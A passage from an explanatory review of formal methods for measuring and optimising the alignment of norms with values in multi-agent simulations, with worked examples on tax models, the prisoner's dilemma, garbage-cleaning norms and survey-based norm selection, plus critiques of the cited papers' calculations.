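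*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects more generally to representing human values as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a single number for how good it is. People want some things for the sake of others, and a single number loses this hierarchy. For example, the highway's total of −5.4 does not show that the driver chose it to save fuel and accepted a longer trip. A program that keeps the separate scores can give that reason, but not why the driver wants to save fuel, which might be to protect the climate or to save money.

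## The degree to which a norm is aligned with a value

Besides scoring states, judging a norm requires working out which states it leads to and combining their scores into one number. Sierra and colleagues presented a formula for this at a workshop in 2019, and much of the later work uses or changes it. Researchers had often relied on functions that measure how far a norm promotes a value, but Serramia and colleagues observe that few had formalised them and cite this formula as an exception.

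### The average change per step

The calculation starts from an agent's preferences between states. Prf(s, s′) is how much the agent prefers state s′ to state s by the standard of a given value. Sierra and colleagues call the world as changed by a norm a normative world. For a norm n and a value v, they take every path through the normative world and compute:

Algn(n, v) = Σₚ Σₖ Prf(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) / Σₚ length(p)

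Here p runs over the paths and k over the steps of each path, so sₖ₋₁ and sₖ are the states before and after step k. The numerator adds up the changes for better or worse on all the paths, and the denominator counts the steps. The degree of alignment is therefore the average change per step, as judged by one agent.

Relative alignment compares two norms by subtraction:

RAlgn(n₁/n₂, v) = Algn(n₁, v) − Algn(n₂, v)

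A positive result means that n₁ is better aligned with the value than n₂.

### Counting paths

In the society with ten coins, sharing leads from Uneven to Even and is worth 0.75, grabbing leads back and is worth −0.75, and waiting is worth 0. Suppose every path has two steps and can start in either state. Without a norm there are eight such paths, and their gains and losses cancel, so the degree is 0.

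If a regimented norm makes grabbing impossible, four paths remain. One starts in Even, where the agents can only wait. In the other three, which start in Uneven, the agents wait twice, wait and then share, or share and then wait. Two of the four paths include sharing, so the degree is 1.5/8, or about 0.19.

A sanction that always makes the grabber hand the coins back also keeps the society in Even, but its degree of alignment is lower. Grabbing now counts as a step from Even to Even, which brings the number of paths back up to eight. Three of them include sharing, so the degree is 2.25/16, or about 0.14. The two norms should do equally well, because the only difference is that the sanction lets agents who are already equal make a move that has no effect.

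Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a simplification, and they suggest giving unlikely paths less weight. They describe their assumption as all transitions being equally probable, which is not quite the same as counting all paths equally. If agents in Uneven are as likely to wait as to share, then under the ban the path that starts with sharing is twice as likely as either of the paths that start with waiting. Weighting the paths by their probability removes the difference between the norms:

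| | No norm | Grabbing is impossible | Grabber hands the coins back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paths count equally | 0 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Paths count by probability | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Most societies have far too many paths to list, and a society that can return to an earlier state has infinitely many. Sierra and colleagues therefore fix the length of a path at l steps and draw x paths at random, so the denominator of the formula becomes x × l. The usual way to draw paths is by simulation, which produces likely paths more often, so in practice the sampled version estimates the weighted average.

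### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

The example in the paper is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. Two players, α and β, play it repeatedly. The state of the world is what each has won so far, written (x, y). Sierra and colleagues compare having no tax with a flat tax of one third and a graduated tax, which takes nothing from winnings of 3, takes 3 from winnings of 6 and takes 5 from winnings of 9. The players keep the following amounts per round, with α's first:

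| | No tax | One-third tax | Graduated tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Only β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Only α defects | 9, 0 | 6, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The tax money leaves the game, and under the graduated tax two cooperators end up with no more than two defectors do. A measure of equality does not capture this loss.

The first of the paper's four formulas for equality subtracts the gap after the round from the gap before it, each as a fraction of the larger fortune:

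Prf = |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)

Suppose both players cooperate in round one and only β defects in round two. Without a tax, the state goes from (6, 6) to (6, 15), the gap rises from 0 to 9/15, and the preference for round two is −0.6. With the one-third tax, the state goes from (4, 4) to (4, 10), and the preference is again −0.6. With the graduated tax, the state goes from (3, 3) to (3, 7), and the preference is −4/7, or about −0.57.

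A proportional tax shrinks both fortunes by the same factor, so it leaves their ratio untouched. The other three formulas also consist of ratios:

| Reading of equality | α's preference for the move from (x, y) to (x′, y′) |
|---|---|
| Gap and gain | (1 − \|x′ − y′\| / max(x′, y′)) × (x′ − x) / x′ |
| Relative gain | ½ (x′ − x) / x′ − ½ (y′ − y) / y′ |
| Own gain | (x′ − x) / x′ |

By any of these formulas, then, the one-third tax has to score the same as no tax if the players make the same moves.

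Sierra and colleagues simulated 20,000 games of ten rounds for each combination of norm, formula and style of play. The players have no strategy. In most of the settings one player always makes the same move and the other picks moves at random, and in the last setting both pick at random. The paper gives the order of the norms but not the degrees:

| Reading | α always cooperates | α always defects | β always cooperates | β always defects | Both random |
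|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Graduated first | Graduated first | Graduated first | Graduated first | Tie |
| Gap and gain | Tie | Tie | Tie | Graduated first | Tie |
| Relative gain | Tie | Tie | Tie | Graduated first | Tie |
| Own gain | No tax, then one-third, then graduated | Misprinted | Tie | One-third last, others tie | Tie |

Whenever the graduated tax ranks first, the other two norms tie. Sierra and colleagues conclude that moderate supporters of equality, who also care about their own gain, do not prefer any one norm unless β keeps defecting and gets ahead of the other player. If both players move at random, the society is egalitarian anyway, so no norm improves on another.

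### Which ties are real

Random moves make it possible to calculate the expected degrees exactly, and the results do not all match the table. At the start both players have nothing, so the gap formula divides zero by zero. The obvious remedy is to count that state as perfectly equal, and the gap formula then gives:

| | No tax or one-third tax | Graduated tax |
|---|---|---|
| One player always cooperates | −0.059 | −0.056 |
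| One player always defects | −0.073 | −0.056 |
| Both random | −0.028 | −0.023 |

The graduated tax ranks first even when both players move at random. Whatever moves they make, it never leaves a wider gap between them than having no tax. It takes more than half of what a lone defector wins and at most half of what the players win when they make the same move. The society is egalitarian only on average over many games. In any one game one player is luckier, and without a tax the poorer player finishes on average 28 per cent behind the richer one.

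The margin in that last row is 0.0045, which is larger than the 0.0026 margin by which the graduated tax ranks first when one player always cooperates. The sampling error with 20,000 games is roughly 0.0001, too small to explain the reported tie. Sierra and colleagues do not state how close two degrees had to be to count as equal.

The own-gain formula, by contrast, cannot distinguish the norms at all. If the moves are random and independent, all rounds are alike, so the latest of t rounds contributes on average 1/t of a player's winnings, which is the share the formula measures. The taxes change how much a player wins, but none reduces a win to zero, so the average share stays the same. The relative-gain formula is half the difference between two such shares, so it also scores the norms equally. But gap and gain averages (1 − gap)/t in round t, so it favours the graduated tax in every setting.

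This is simpler than the published table. Two of the four readings of equality always favour the graduated tax, and the other two are indifferent. The strict orders under own gain might come from a program that gave the players starting money, since the size of their winnings would then matter. The paper does not mention starting money.

### Only the ends of a path count

The gap formula subtracts one state's score from another's. Write f(s) for the score of a state, here minus the gap. Adding up the preferences along a path then gives

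[f(s₁) − f(s₀)] + [f(s₂) − f(s₁)] + … + [f(sₗ) − f(sₗ₋₁)] = f(sₗ) − f(s₀)

Every score in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The path's average is therefore the final score minus the initial score, divided by the number of steps. For example, suppose two societies with ten coins start in Uneven. One shares at once and stays in Even for twenty rounds, and the other waits until the last round to share. Both get the same degree of alignment with equality, although the second was unequal almost throughout.

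The cancellation also limits how high the degree can go. The gap lies between 0 and 1, and the players start out equal, so over ten rounds the degree has to fall between −0.1 and 0, and no norm can have a positive degree. Even a norm that kept the players perfectly equal would score 0, which is supposed to mean neutral. A degree of −0.056 means that the players finish with an average gap of 0.56, so the poorer one has less than half as much as the richer one, although the number looks like a slight misalignment.

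Degrees measured over different lengths of time are not comparable. A final gap of 0.6 gives a degree of −0.06 after ten rounds and −0.006 after a hundred. With any score that has fixed limits, the degree of every norm shrinks towards 0 as paths get longer. Ranking norms is safer, as long as they share a starting state and path length.

Sierra and colleagues mention two refinements that would make the degree of alignment depend on the route again, but leave both for future work. One is to give more weight to steps in the distant future. The other is to account for the variance of the preferences, for people who prefer steady improvement to ups and downs.

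### Scoring the states themselves

Another way out is to stop comparing consecutive states. Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, keep the formula and the game but let the preference depend only on the state that the players reach:

Prf = 1 − 2 |x′ − y′| / (x′ + y′)

This is the Gini index for two people, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Since the players start equal, Montes and Sierra thought it more useful to track the inequality that arises later than to compare each state with the last. The formula never divides by zero, because someone wins something in every round. The degree is now the average equality over the whole game, so intermediate states count and good results have positive degrees. In the example of one round of cooperation followed by one in which only β defects, the degree is 0.57 without a tax and 0.60 with the graduated tax. The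 gap formula gives −0.30 and −0.29, respectively.

They used these degrees to compare ways of playing without taxes. In an *alignment equilibrium*, no player can raise their degree of alignment by changing only their own strategy. It resembles a Nash equilibrium, except that players care about a value, which need not be their winnings. In simulations of 10,000 games, two players who both valued equality were in equilibrium whenever they cooperated equally often, even if neither ever cooperated. If α valued personal gain and β valued equality, and both chose moves at random with fixed probabilities, the only equilibrium was for both to defect every time. α always earned more by defecting, and β did best by copying α. Equality is then at its maximum of 1, but each player earns 3 a round instead of the 6 they would earn if both cooperated.

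In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021), the same researchers dropped preferences altogether and scored only the final state. They adopted the viewpoint of an outside examiner, such as a tax authority, who has targets for the society and does not mind how it reaches them. Their 2022 paper turns this into a general definition for a norm system N:

Algn(N, v) = E[fᵥ(final state)]

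Here fᵥ is the semantics function for the value, and E is the average over random paths that the norms allow. The tax model's equality scores of 0.34 and 0.95 use this definition.

If preferences are differences between two state scores, and the start and length of the paths are fixed, the original formula also depends only on the final state. The two versions therefore rank norms in the same order and differ only in scale. In the tax model, the best rules raise equality from 0.34 to 0.95 over ten rounds, an average of about 0.06 per round, or 0.03 if the differences are halved to keep them between −1 and 1. A society without taxes would get 0, because nothing changes.

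An alignment of 0 means that the society got neither better nor worse in the original version, but that it ends up in a neutral condition in the final-state version. In the final-state version, having no taxes scores 0.34 even though the rules do nothing, because the initial distribution of wealth was moderately equal. Relative alignment isolates the effect of the rules, which is 0.95 − 0.34 = 0.61.

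Montes and Sierra mention that one could also use the average or the minimum over all the states on a path. The minimum would suit a value like security, where a single disastrous state matters more than a good final state.

### Averages of averages, and sums

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) restates the original definition for Markov decision processes, partly for AI safety researchers. Its formula averages the preferences along each path and then averages over the paths. If all paths have the same length, as they do in the sampled version, the result is identical to that of Sierra and colleagues. Otherwise, short paths have more influence than in the original. For example, if one path is a single act of sharing, worth 0.75, and another is three acts of waiting, worth 0 each, the original formula gives 0.75/4, or about 0.19, and Barez and Torr's gives 0.75/2, or 0.375.

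Barez and Torr give the example of a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. If the norm is always to drive slowly, the car stays safe and the degree of alignment with safety is 0. If the norm is to drive fast when safe, the car can go from safe to unsafe, a step scored −0.2, and from there to an accident, a step scored −0.4. Barez and Torr put the average over four paths at about −0.22. They do not list the paths, but the average would be −0.225 if the four were staying safe, going from safe to unsafe, going from unsafe to an accident, and going from safe through unsafe to an accident.

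Barez and Torr also give probabilities: driving fast makes a safe car unsafe 80 per cent of the time, and an unsafe car then has an accident 60 per cent of the time. The formula does not use them, because it counts all paths as equally likely. A norm that caused an accident once in a million trips would get the same degree as one that caused an accident on every other trip. The calculation also leaves out the 10 per cent chance, implied by the probabilities, that slow driving does not keep the car safe. Barez and Torr acknowledge that equal likelihood is a simplification and that nobody has tested the formalism on real cases. One passage also mistakenly reverses the sign of the preferences, so that a positive number favours the earlier state, while the example follows the usual convention. This inconsistency could mislead anyone who implements the formalism.

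More recent work often adds up alignment over the steps without dividing by their number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that the alignment of a path with a value is the sum of a reward for each step. A sum suits their drivers better than an average, because travel time is the total over all the road segments. A trip over two segments of five minutes each takes 10 minutes, and a detour over six segments of three minutes each takes 18. An average per segment would favour the detour.

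*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines alignment as an ordering of paths from less to more aligned with a value, with ties allowed. A numerical function then represents the ordering. Because the ordering has no neutral point, a score of 0 does not show whether a path is good or bad by the standard of the value.

### Several values, agents or norms

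Sierra and colleagues extend the degree of alignment to groups of agents and sets of values by combining the preferences before averaging over the steps. They leave the choice of method open but note that the order of combination can matter. Suppose Ana judges that a norm changes security by 0.8 and privacy by −0.2, while Ben judges that it changes security by −0.2 and privacy by 0.8. Taking each person's lower number and then the mean across people gives −0.2. Taking the mean for each value first and then the lower of the two means gives 0.3. Using the mean at both stages gives 0.3 in either order.

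They also ask which way of combining people's preferences is best, and formally define it as the one that yields the highest degree of alignment. This criterion is strange because a method can score higher by ignoring the people whom the norms harm.

Montes and Sierra combine two values in the tax model, equality and fairness. Fairness here means that tax evaders end up in the poorest fifth of the population. The combined score of a state is the product of the two scores, with a minus sign if both are negative, so that two negative scores do not give a positive one. The formula is meant to demand both values at once, but improving one value can lower the combined score. A state that scores −0.5 on both values gets −0.25. If its fairness rises to 0.9 and its equality stays the same, the combined score falls to −0.45.

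To measure how well a set of norms is aligned with a value, one applies all the norms to the world together and calculates a single degree. This degree generally cannot be calculated from the degrees of the individual norms. For example, a fine for tax evasion does nothing if the authorities never catch anyone, and catching evaders achieves less without a fine. Finding the best combination therefore requires searching over whole sets of norms.

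## Searching for the best-aligned norms by simulation

In the tax model, a norm system consists of twelve numbers. Five are tax rates, one for each fifth of the population from the poorest to the richest. Five are the shares of the common fund returned to each fifth. The other two are the chance of catching an evader, which may not exceed 50 per cent, and the fine. Because the shares must add up to 100 per cent, the last follows from the other four, and only eleven numbers can be chosen independently. Trying just ten values for each would mean simulating a hundred billion norm systems.

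Montes and Sierra search this space with a method that they intend for other societies too. The designer first lists the variables that describe the society, here each agent's wealth and the fifth of the wealth distribution it belongs to. The designer then specifies the norms, with their adjustable parameters and the limits on those parameters, and finally a semantics function for each value. A search program looks for the parameter settings with the highest simulated score. The parameters need not be numbers. Montes and Sierra mention a norm about television whose only parameter is whether the viewer is under age.

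### Breeding tax codes

The search program is a genetic algorithm, which treats candidate solutions as a breeding population:

1. The program makes 100 norm systems at random.
2. It simulates the society under each of them 500 times, for ten rounds at a time, and averages the scores of the final states.
3. To pick a parent, it draws two norm systems at random and keeps the one with the higher score. It picks a second parent the same way and blends the two, so each of the offspring's numbers lies between the parents' numbers or slightly outside that range.
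4. The offspring replace the old population, except that the five best old systems take the place of the five worst new ones.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until a system scores above 0.9, until 50 generations bring no improvement, or until it has run 500 generations.

The algorithm suits the problem because it needs only scores. Many other search methods need a formula for how the score changes with each parameter, which is hard to derive for a simulation.

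| Search target | Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth | Shares of the fund | Chance of catching | Fine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 44% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 45% | 56% | 0.93 |
| Both combined | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% | 31% | 77% | 0.66 |

Montes and Sierra call these norm systems optimal, but the first two searches could stop as soon as a system passed 0.9, so better ones may exist.

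The equality system taxes everyone at fairly similar rates and shares the money out fairly evenly. The fairness score is 2P − 1, where P is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, so a score of 0.93 means that more than 96 per cent of them do. The fairness system has a lower fine than the equality system, but evaders stay poor because the poorest fifth receives only 2 per cent of the fund. Anyone who falls into it has little chance of getting out. That fifth contains 40 agents and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are stuck there too. Most honest agents end up in the lower half of the original range of wealth. The semantics function doesn't measure these effects on honest agents, because it depends only on where the evaders rank.

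### When norms for one value meet another

Montes and Sierra also scored each norm system on the values it was not tuned for:

| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes or fines | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| Tuned for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Tuned for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Tuned for both combined | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Tuned for compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

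In their 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra concluded that pursuing equality harms fairness, while pursuing fairness helps equality somewhat. The first row, which they added in 2022 and which shows the society without taxes, suggests otherwise. There, about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth, as one would expect by chance, and fairness is −0.59. The equality norms raise fairness by 0.31 and the fairness norms raise equality by 0.26, so pursuing either value helps the other by a similar amount. The equality norms are still lenient toward evaders, since only about 36 per cent of them end up in the poorest fifth and many of the others become the richest agents in the society.

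Because the combined score is a product, it can fall when alignment with a value improves. The equality norms do better than having no taxes by both standards, yet their combined score is lower, at −0.26 compared with −0.22.

Montes and Sierra's notion of compatibility avoids the multiplication. Values are compatible to degree d under a norm system if the system scores at least d on each value. The highest such d is the system's lowest score, which is −0.28 for the equality norms and 0.71 for the norms tuned for both values combined. A further search for the norm system with the highest d found one that scores 0.74 on both values. Under these norms the society splits into two narrow bands of wealth, one above 50 and one below, with all the evaders in the lower band. The fine is 85 per cent, the highest in any of the four systems. Compared with the norms for the combined score, equality rises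 by 0.03 and fairness falls by 0.14. Montes and Sierra concede that this could be seen as little improvement.

### How much each norm contributes

A designer may also want to know how much each norm contributes to the result. Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value from game theory, which divides the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. ("Value" here means an amount of credit, not a value such as equality.) One adds the norms one at a time, notes how much each raises the degree of alignment, and averages each norm's contribution over every possible order.

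In an invented example with two norms, catching evaders alone raises the score by 0.2, a fine alone does nothing, and the two together raise it by 0.6. If catching is added first, it is credited with 0.2 and the fine with 0.4. If the fine is added first, it is credited with 0 and catching with 0.6. Averaged over the two orders, catching gets 0.4 and the fine 0.2.

Leaving a norm out means setting its parameters to a baseline where nobody's wealth changes, because nobody is taxed, caught or fined and each fifth gets an equal share of an empty fund. Whatever order the norms are added in, the gains add up to the full system's score minus the baseline's, so the Shapley values do too.

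| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Chance of catching | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Score minus baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

The values in the first two columns add up correctly, but those in the third do not. Montes and Sierra's appendix gives the sum as 0.88, while the four printed values add up to 0.83, and rounding can explain at most 0.02 of the gap. The combined score of 0.66 for the norms tuned to both equality and fairness may be too high. For the norms tuned to only one of these values, the combined score is almost exactly the product of the two separate scores. For the norms tuned to both, the product is 0.71 × 0.88, or about 0.62, and for the baseline it is −0.20 instead of −0.22. These two products differ by 0.82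 or 0.83, depending on rounding, which agrees with the sum of the printed Shapley values. A search that keeps the highest of thousands of noisy estimates tends to overestimate the best score, which could account for part of the excess.

Montes and Sierra conclude from the equality column that collecting taxes already narrows the gaps in wealth and that redistribution hardly matters. They misread the baseline, which still gives each fifth an equal share of the fund when the redistribution norm is left out. The 0.03 therefore measures only the effect of departing from equal shares. Suppose the five groups start with average wealth of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Collecting taxes at the equality system's rates lowers the Gini index between the groups only from 0.32 to 0.31, because the rates are nearly proportional. Paying the money back lowers it to 0.21. This effect is attributed to the tax rates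 because without a tax there is no money to pay back.

A norm with a Shapley value of 0 can still affect the score. In the system for both values, adding a norm sometimes lowers the score, so the tax rates may raise it when norms are added in some orders, lower it in others and average out at 0.

### Agents who choose how to behave

Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how agents make decisions, although the taxpayers in their model make none. In their work on alignment equilibria, agents do make decisions, but the game has no taxes.

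Besides a model in which both players move at random, Montes and Sierra simulated a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which only β does, cooperating with a fixed probability. α tosses a coin in the first round and then follows one of three strategies. Tit-for-tat copies β's last move, "mostly cooperate" defects only if both players have just defected, and "mostly defect" cooperates only if both have just cooperated. The equilibrium outcome depends on what α values. If α values equality, α can play tit-for-tat and β always cooperates, even if β cares only about personal gain, because tit-for-tat repays cooperation. If α values gain, α plays "mostly defect" and β never cooperates, even if β values equality.

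Montes and Sierra also define a Pareto optimal alignment, in which no change of strategies can raise one player's degree of alignment without lowering the other's. Of the equilibria, only the cooperative ones meet this standard.

Montes and Sierra's list of equilibria has some mistakes. It includes α playing tit-for-tat against a β who never cooperates when both want gain, although β would earn more by cooperating. It also seems to miss an equilibrium between two players who value equality, in which α mostly defects and β never cooperates. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, yet their degree of alignment is about 0.65, compared with about 0.74 if they cooperate. So good values do not guarantee a good equilibrium, but a norm might be able to move the players to a better one. Montes and Sierra leave the effect of taxes, fines and bans on equilibria to future work.

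### A menu of trade-offs

Before searching for norms that serve both values, Montes and Sierra had to decide how to combine the two scores. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, postpone that choice. Their model, NOVA, scores each value separately and looks for norm systems that no other system dominates. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. In Montes and Sierra's results, all four tuned systems dominate having no taxes, but none dominates another. A set of undominated solutions is called a Pareto front, and people can choose from it once they see the trade-offs between values.

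Riad and colleagues applied this to the tax society, first with two values and then with five. The government wants equality. The richest fifth wants a large share of total wealth, the next richest wants large gains from the fund, the middle fifth wants fairness, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. The second-poorest fifth is not assigned a value. Riad's team ran four existing evolutionary algorithms 30 times each. Three of them, NSGA-II, SPEA2 and MOEA/DD, did about equally well with two values, and MOEA/DD was the most reliable with five.

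The 200 agents then vote for one solution from the front. Each agent picks a norm at random and votes for the solution with the best setting for that norm, so the vote does not depend on the agents' values. In the five-value case, the winning solution taxes the poorest fifth at 71 per cent, the highest rate of all, although that group's only goal was a low rate.

In the two-value case, the chosen solution scores 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, and Riad and colleagues conclude that NOVA outperforms Montes and Sierra's method. The printed norms do not support the comparison. They set the chance of catching an evader at 92 per cent, although the model caps it at 50 per cent, and the shares of the fund add up to 276 per cent. The program may rescale the shares before using them, but the paper does not mention this. In an earlier version, Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2022)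 report fairness scores as high as 7 on a scale that ends at 1. Returning a front is a sound idea, but these numbers do not show how good the trade-offs are.

### Poverty policies in Barcelona

*Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) simulates policies taken from Spanish and Barcelona law. Its 100 agents have ages, incomes and rents drawn from data on four districts of the city. Each agent has needs, such as food, shelter and friendship, that grow more urgent over time. In its free time, it picks the action it expects to satisfy its most urgent and important needs, but it always obeys the rules. Each run covers four months.

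A group of non-profit organisations helped to label three of the six norms as discriminating against the poor:

| Norm | Label | Effect on the Gini index by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit of 700 a month | Not discriminatory | Falls |
| Minimum income of 735 a month for people without money | Not discriminatory | Rises about 3.5% |
| Housing for homeless people | Not discriminatory | Rises about 3.5% |
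| Fine for sleeping on the street or for minor crimes | Discriminatory | Rises about 3.5% |
| Prison for those who cannot pay the fine | Discriminatory | Rises 18.3% |
| Eviction of people who run out of money | Discriminatory | Rises 4.7% |

Six norms give only 64 possible combinations, so Aguilera and colleagues simulated each one ten times instead of searching. The three non-discriminatory norms together gave the lowest Gini index, 0.405, and adopting every norm except the unemployment benefit gave the highest, 0.600. On Montes and Sierra's scale for equality, these are degrees of alignment of 0.19 and −0.20. Without any norms, 24 per cent of agents ended up with no money, compared with 7 per cent under the three non-discriminatory norms and 39 per cent under the three discriminatory ones.

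Aguilera and colleagues take this as evidence that discrimination against the poor is associated with greater inequality. The groups of norms do differ this way, but the labels do not reliably predict the effects of single norms. By themselves, the minimum income and the housing policy raised inequality about as much as the fine did, and a change of 3.5 per cent is no larger than the typical variation between runs. The unemployment benefit and the prison rule probably account for most of the difference between the groups. Calculating each norm's Shapley value from the 64 combinations would test this, but the paper compares only single norms and groups.

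Wealth is also a narrow measure of poverty. In a follow-up, *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025) propose judging homelessness policies by whether they expand people's real opportunities. Their simulated agents learn by trial and error.

### Searches with language models

Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to search for norms and to play the agents. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a model plays 100 workers who choose how many hours to work, and a planner sets the rates for seven tax brackets. The baselines are the US federal rates of 2024 and a schedule based on economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal taxes. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner produced a better social outcome than three other tax systems, including Saez's, by increasing equality without much loss of output. Workers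 who choose their hours can respond to a high tax by working less, which Montes and Sierra's taxpayers cannot do.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved rules written in plain English. Six language-model agents in two teams gather materials for building projects on a small grid, and every ten turns an overseer eliminates the one that has contributed least. The score for a set of rules is

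0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict,

with a minimum of 0. The overseer leaves at most two agents alive, so the score cannot exceed 0.6. As in the tax model, the program keeps the best candidates and varies them, but here a language model rewrites the rules instead of blending numbers. The best rules averaged 0.556. Rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote with the score in mind got 0.332, and instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest got 0.249. The evolved rules were concrete, such as to deposit materials immediately, and the agents almost stopped talking to each other.

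Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared evolved rules with rules that the agents proposed and voted on. One of their three games resembles the tax model. Each player gets ten tokens a round and decides how many to put into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and shares out equally. The evolved rules told players to contribute everything and to pay a token to punish anyone who did not. These rules scored 0.470, against 0.380 for the agents' own rules and 0.332 for no rules. In 30 runs across the three games, the agents never proposed such a punishment. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a group is reluctant to make rules that punish its own members.

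They then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every ten tokens put into the pool came back as 7.5, and kept the evolved rules unchanged. Players still contributed everything and punished those who held back. The evolved rules now did worst, scoring 0.477 against 0.536 for the agents' own rules and 0.513 for no rules. Montes and Sierra's tax codes could fail in the same way, because they come from a society whose common fund grows by 5 per cent each round, and neither of the two papers on them tries another rate.

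## Selecting norms by judging the actions they regulate

In the method of Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, a policymaker lists candidate norms, each acceptable on its own, and ranks the values that matter. A program then picks the subset of candidates that best fits those values, without simulating the society. The researchers call this task the value-aligned norm selection problem.

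In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (2018), Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had the policymaker rate every norm directly, from −1 (totally demotes a value) to 1 (totally promotes it). Serramia and colleagues (2023) instead calculate the ratings from judgements of the actions that the norms regulate.

### From actions to norms

For each value, an action has a score p for performing it and a score s for skipping it. A norm about the action then promotes the value to this degree:

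- Obligation: (p − s) / 2
- Permission: c × (p − s) / 2
- Prohibition: −(p − s) / 2

The policymaker sets c between 0 and 1. At 0, permissions count for nothing, and at 1 they count as much as obligations.

The formula does not fit well with the ethics behind it. Serramia and colleagues draw on philosophers who hold that an obligation suits an action that is good to perform and bad to skip, while a permission suits an action that is good to perform. Sharing one's coins, rated 0.8 for performing and 0 for skipping, is generous but not a duty. Yet the formula gives an obligation to share 0.4 and a permission to share at most 0.4. Serramia Amoros's doctoral thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection* (2021), also defines a "supererogatory" promotion function, named after the philosophers' term for good acts beyond duty.

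### The civility game

In the paper's running example, agents walk from one point to another and find garbage in their way. They can carry it to a bin or kick it aside. The policymaker cares about civility and timeliness and judges three actions:

| Action | Civility (perform, skip) | Timeliness (perform, skip) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the garbage in one's way | 0.8, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Clean all the garbage one sees | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
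| Kick the garbage aside | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The candidate norms are an obligation to do the first, an obligation to do the second and a permission to do the third. To score a norm system, one multiplies each norm's promotion of each value by the value's weight and adds everything up. Civility ranks above timeliness, so it gets a weight of 2 and timeliness gets 1. With c set to 1, the scores are:

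| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean the garbage in one's way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean all the garbage one sees | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick the garbage aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Norms cannot go together if they are exclusive or redundant. Exclusive norms contradict each other. For example, the permission to kick contradicts both duties to clean. Redundant norms overlap, as when the duty to clean everything already covers the garbage in one's way. Serramia and colleagues call a norm system sound if it contains no exclusive or redundant pairs.

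The policymaker can find the best sound norm system by solving a binary integer program, in which each norm has a variable that is 1 if the norm is adopted and 0 if not. In this example, the program maximises 0.3x₁ + 0x₂ − x₃, and the variables of any two exclusive or redundant norms can add up to at most 1. The solution is x₁ = 1, so the policymaker adopts the norm that requires agents to clean the garbage in their way.

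That answer depends on the weight of 2, which the ranking does not supply. If timeliness keeps a weight of 1 and civility gets w, the three norms score 0.4w − 0.5, 0.5w − 1 and 1 − w:

| Weight of civility | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Between 1 and 1.25 | No norm at all |
| Between 1.25 and 5 | Must clean the garbage in one's way |
| Above 5 | Must clean all the garbage one sees |

Civility ranks above timeliness in every row, so the same ranking can give three different answers. The paper's example method for setting weights makes this worse, because a value's weight depends on how many values rank below it. If the policymaker adds two values unrelated to garbage and ranks them between civility and timeliness, the weight of civility rises to 8 and the stricter duty is selected.

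### Adoption and divorce in three countries

Serramia and colleagues also tried the method on data from the 2017 European Values Study, a survey of citizens in dozens of countries. They considered norms that permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples and divorce in justified cases. The values were religion and permissiveness. In each country, the weight of religion was the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness was the remaining share.

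The judgements come from two other questions, which asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. The answers of religious respondents, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, give each action's score under the value of religion, and those of the other respondents give its score under permissiveness. The survey did not ask about skipping the actions, so Serramia and colleagues assumed that skipping an action has the opposite score to performing it.

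| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: religion, permissiveness | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.72, 0.28 | 0.22, 0.78 |
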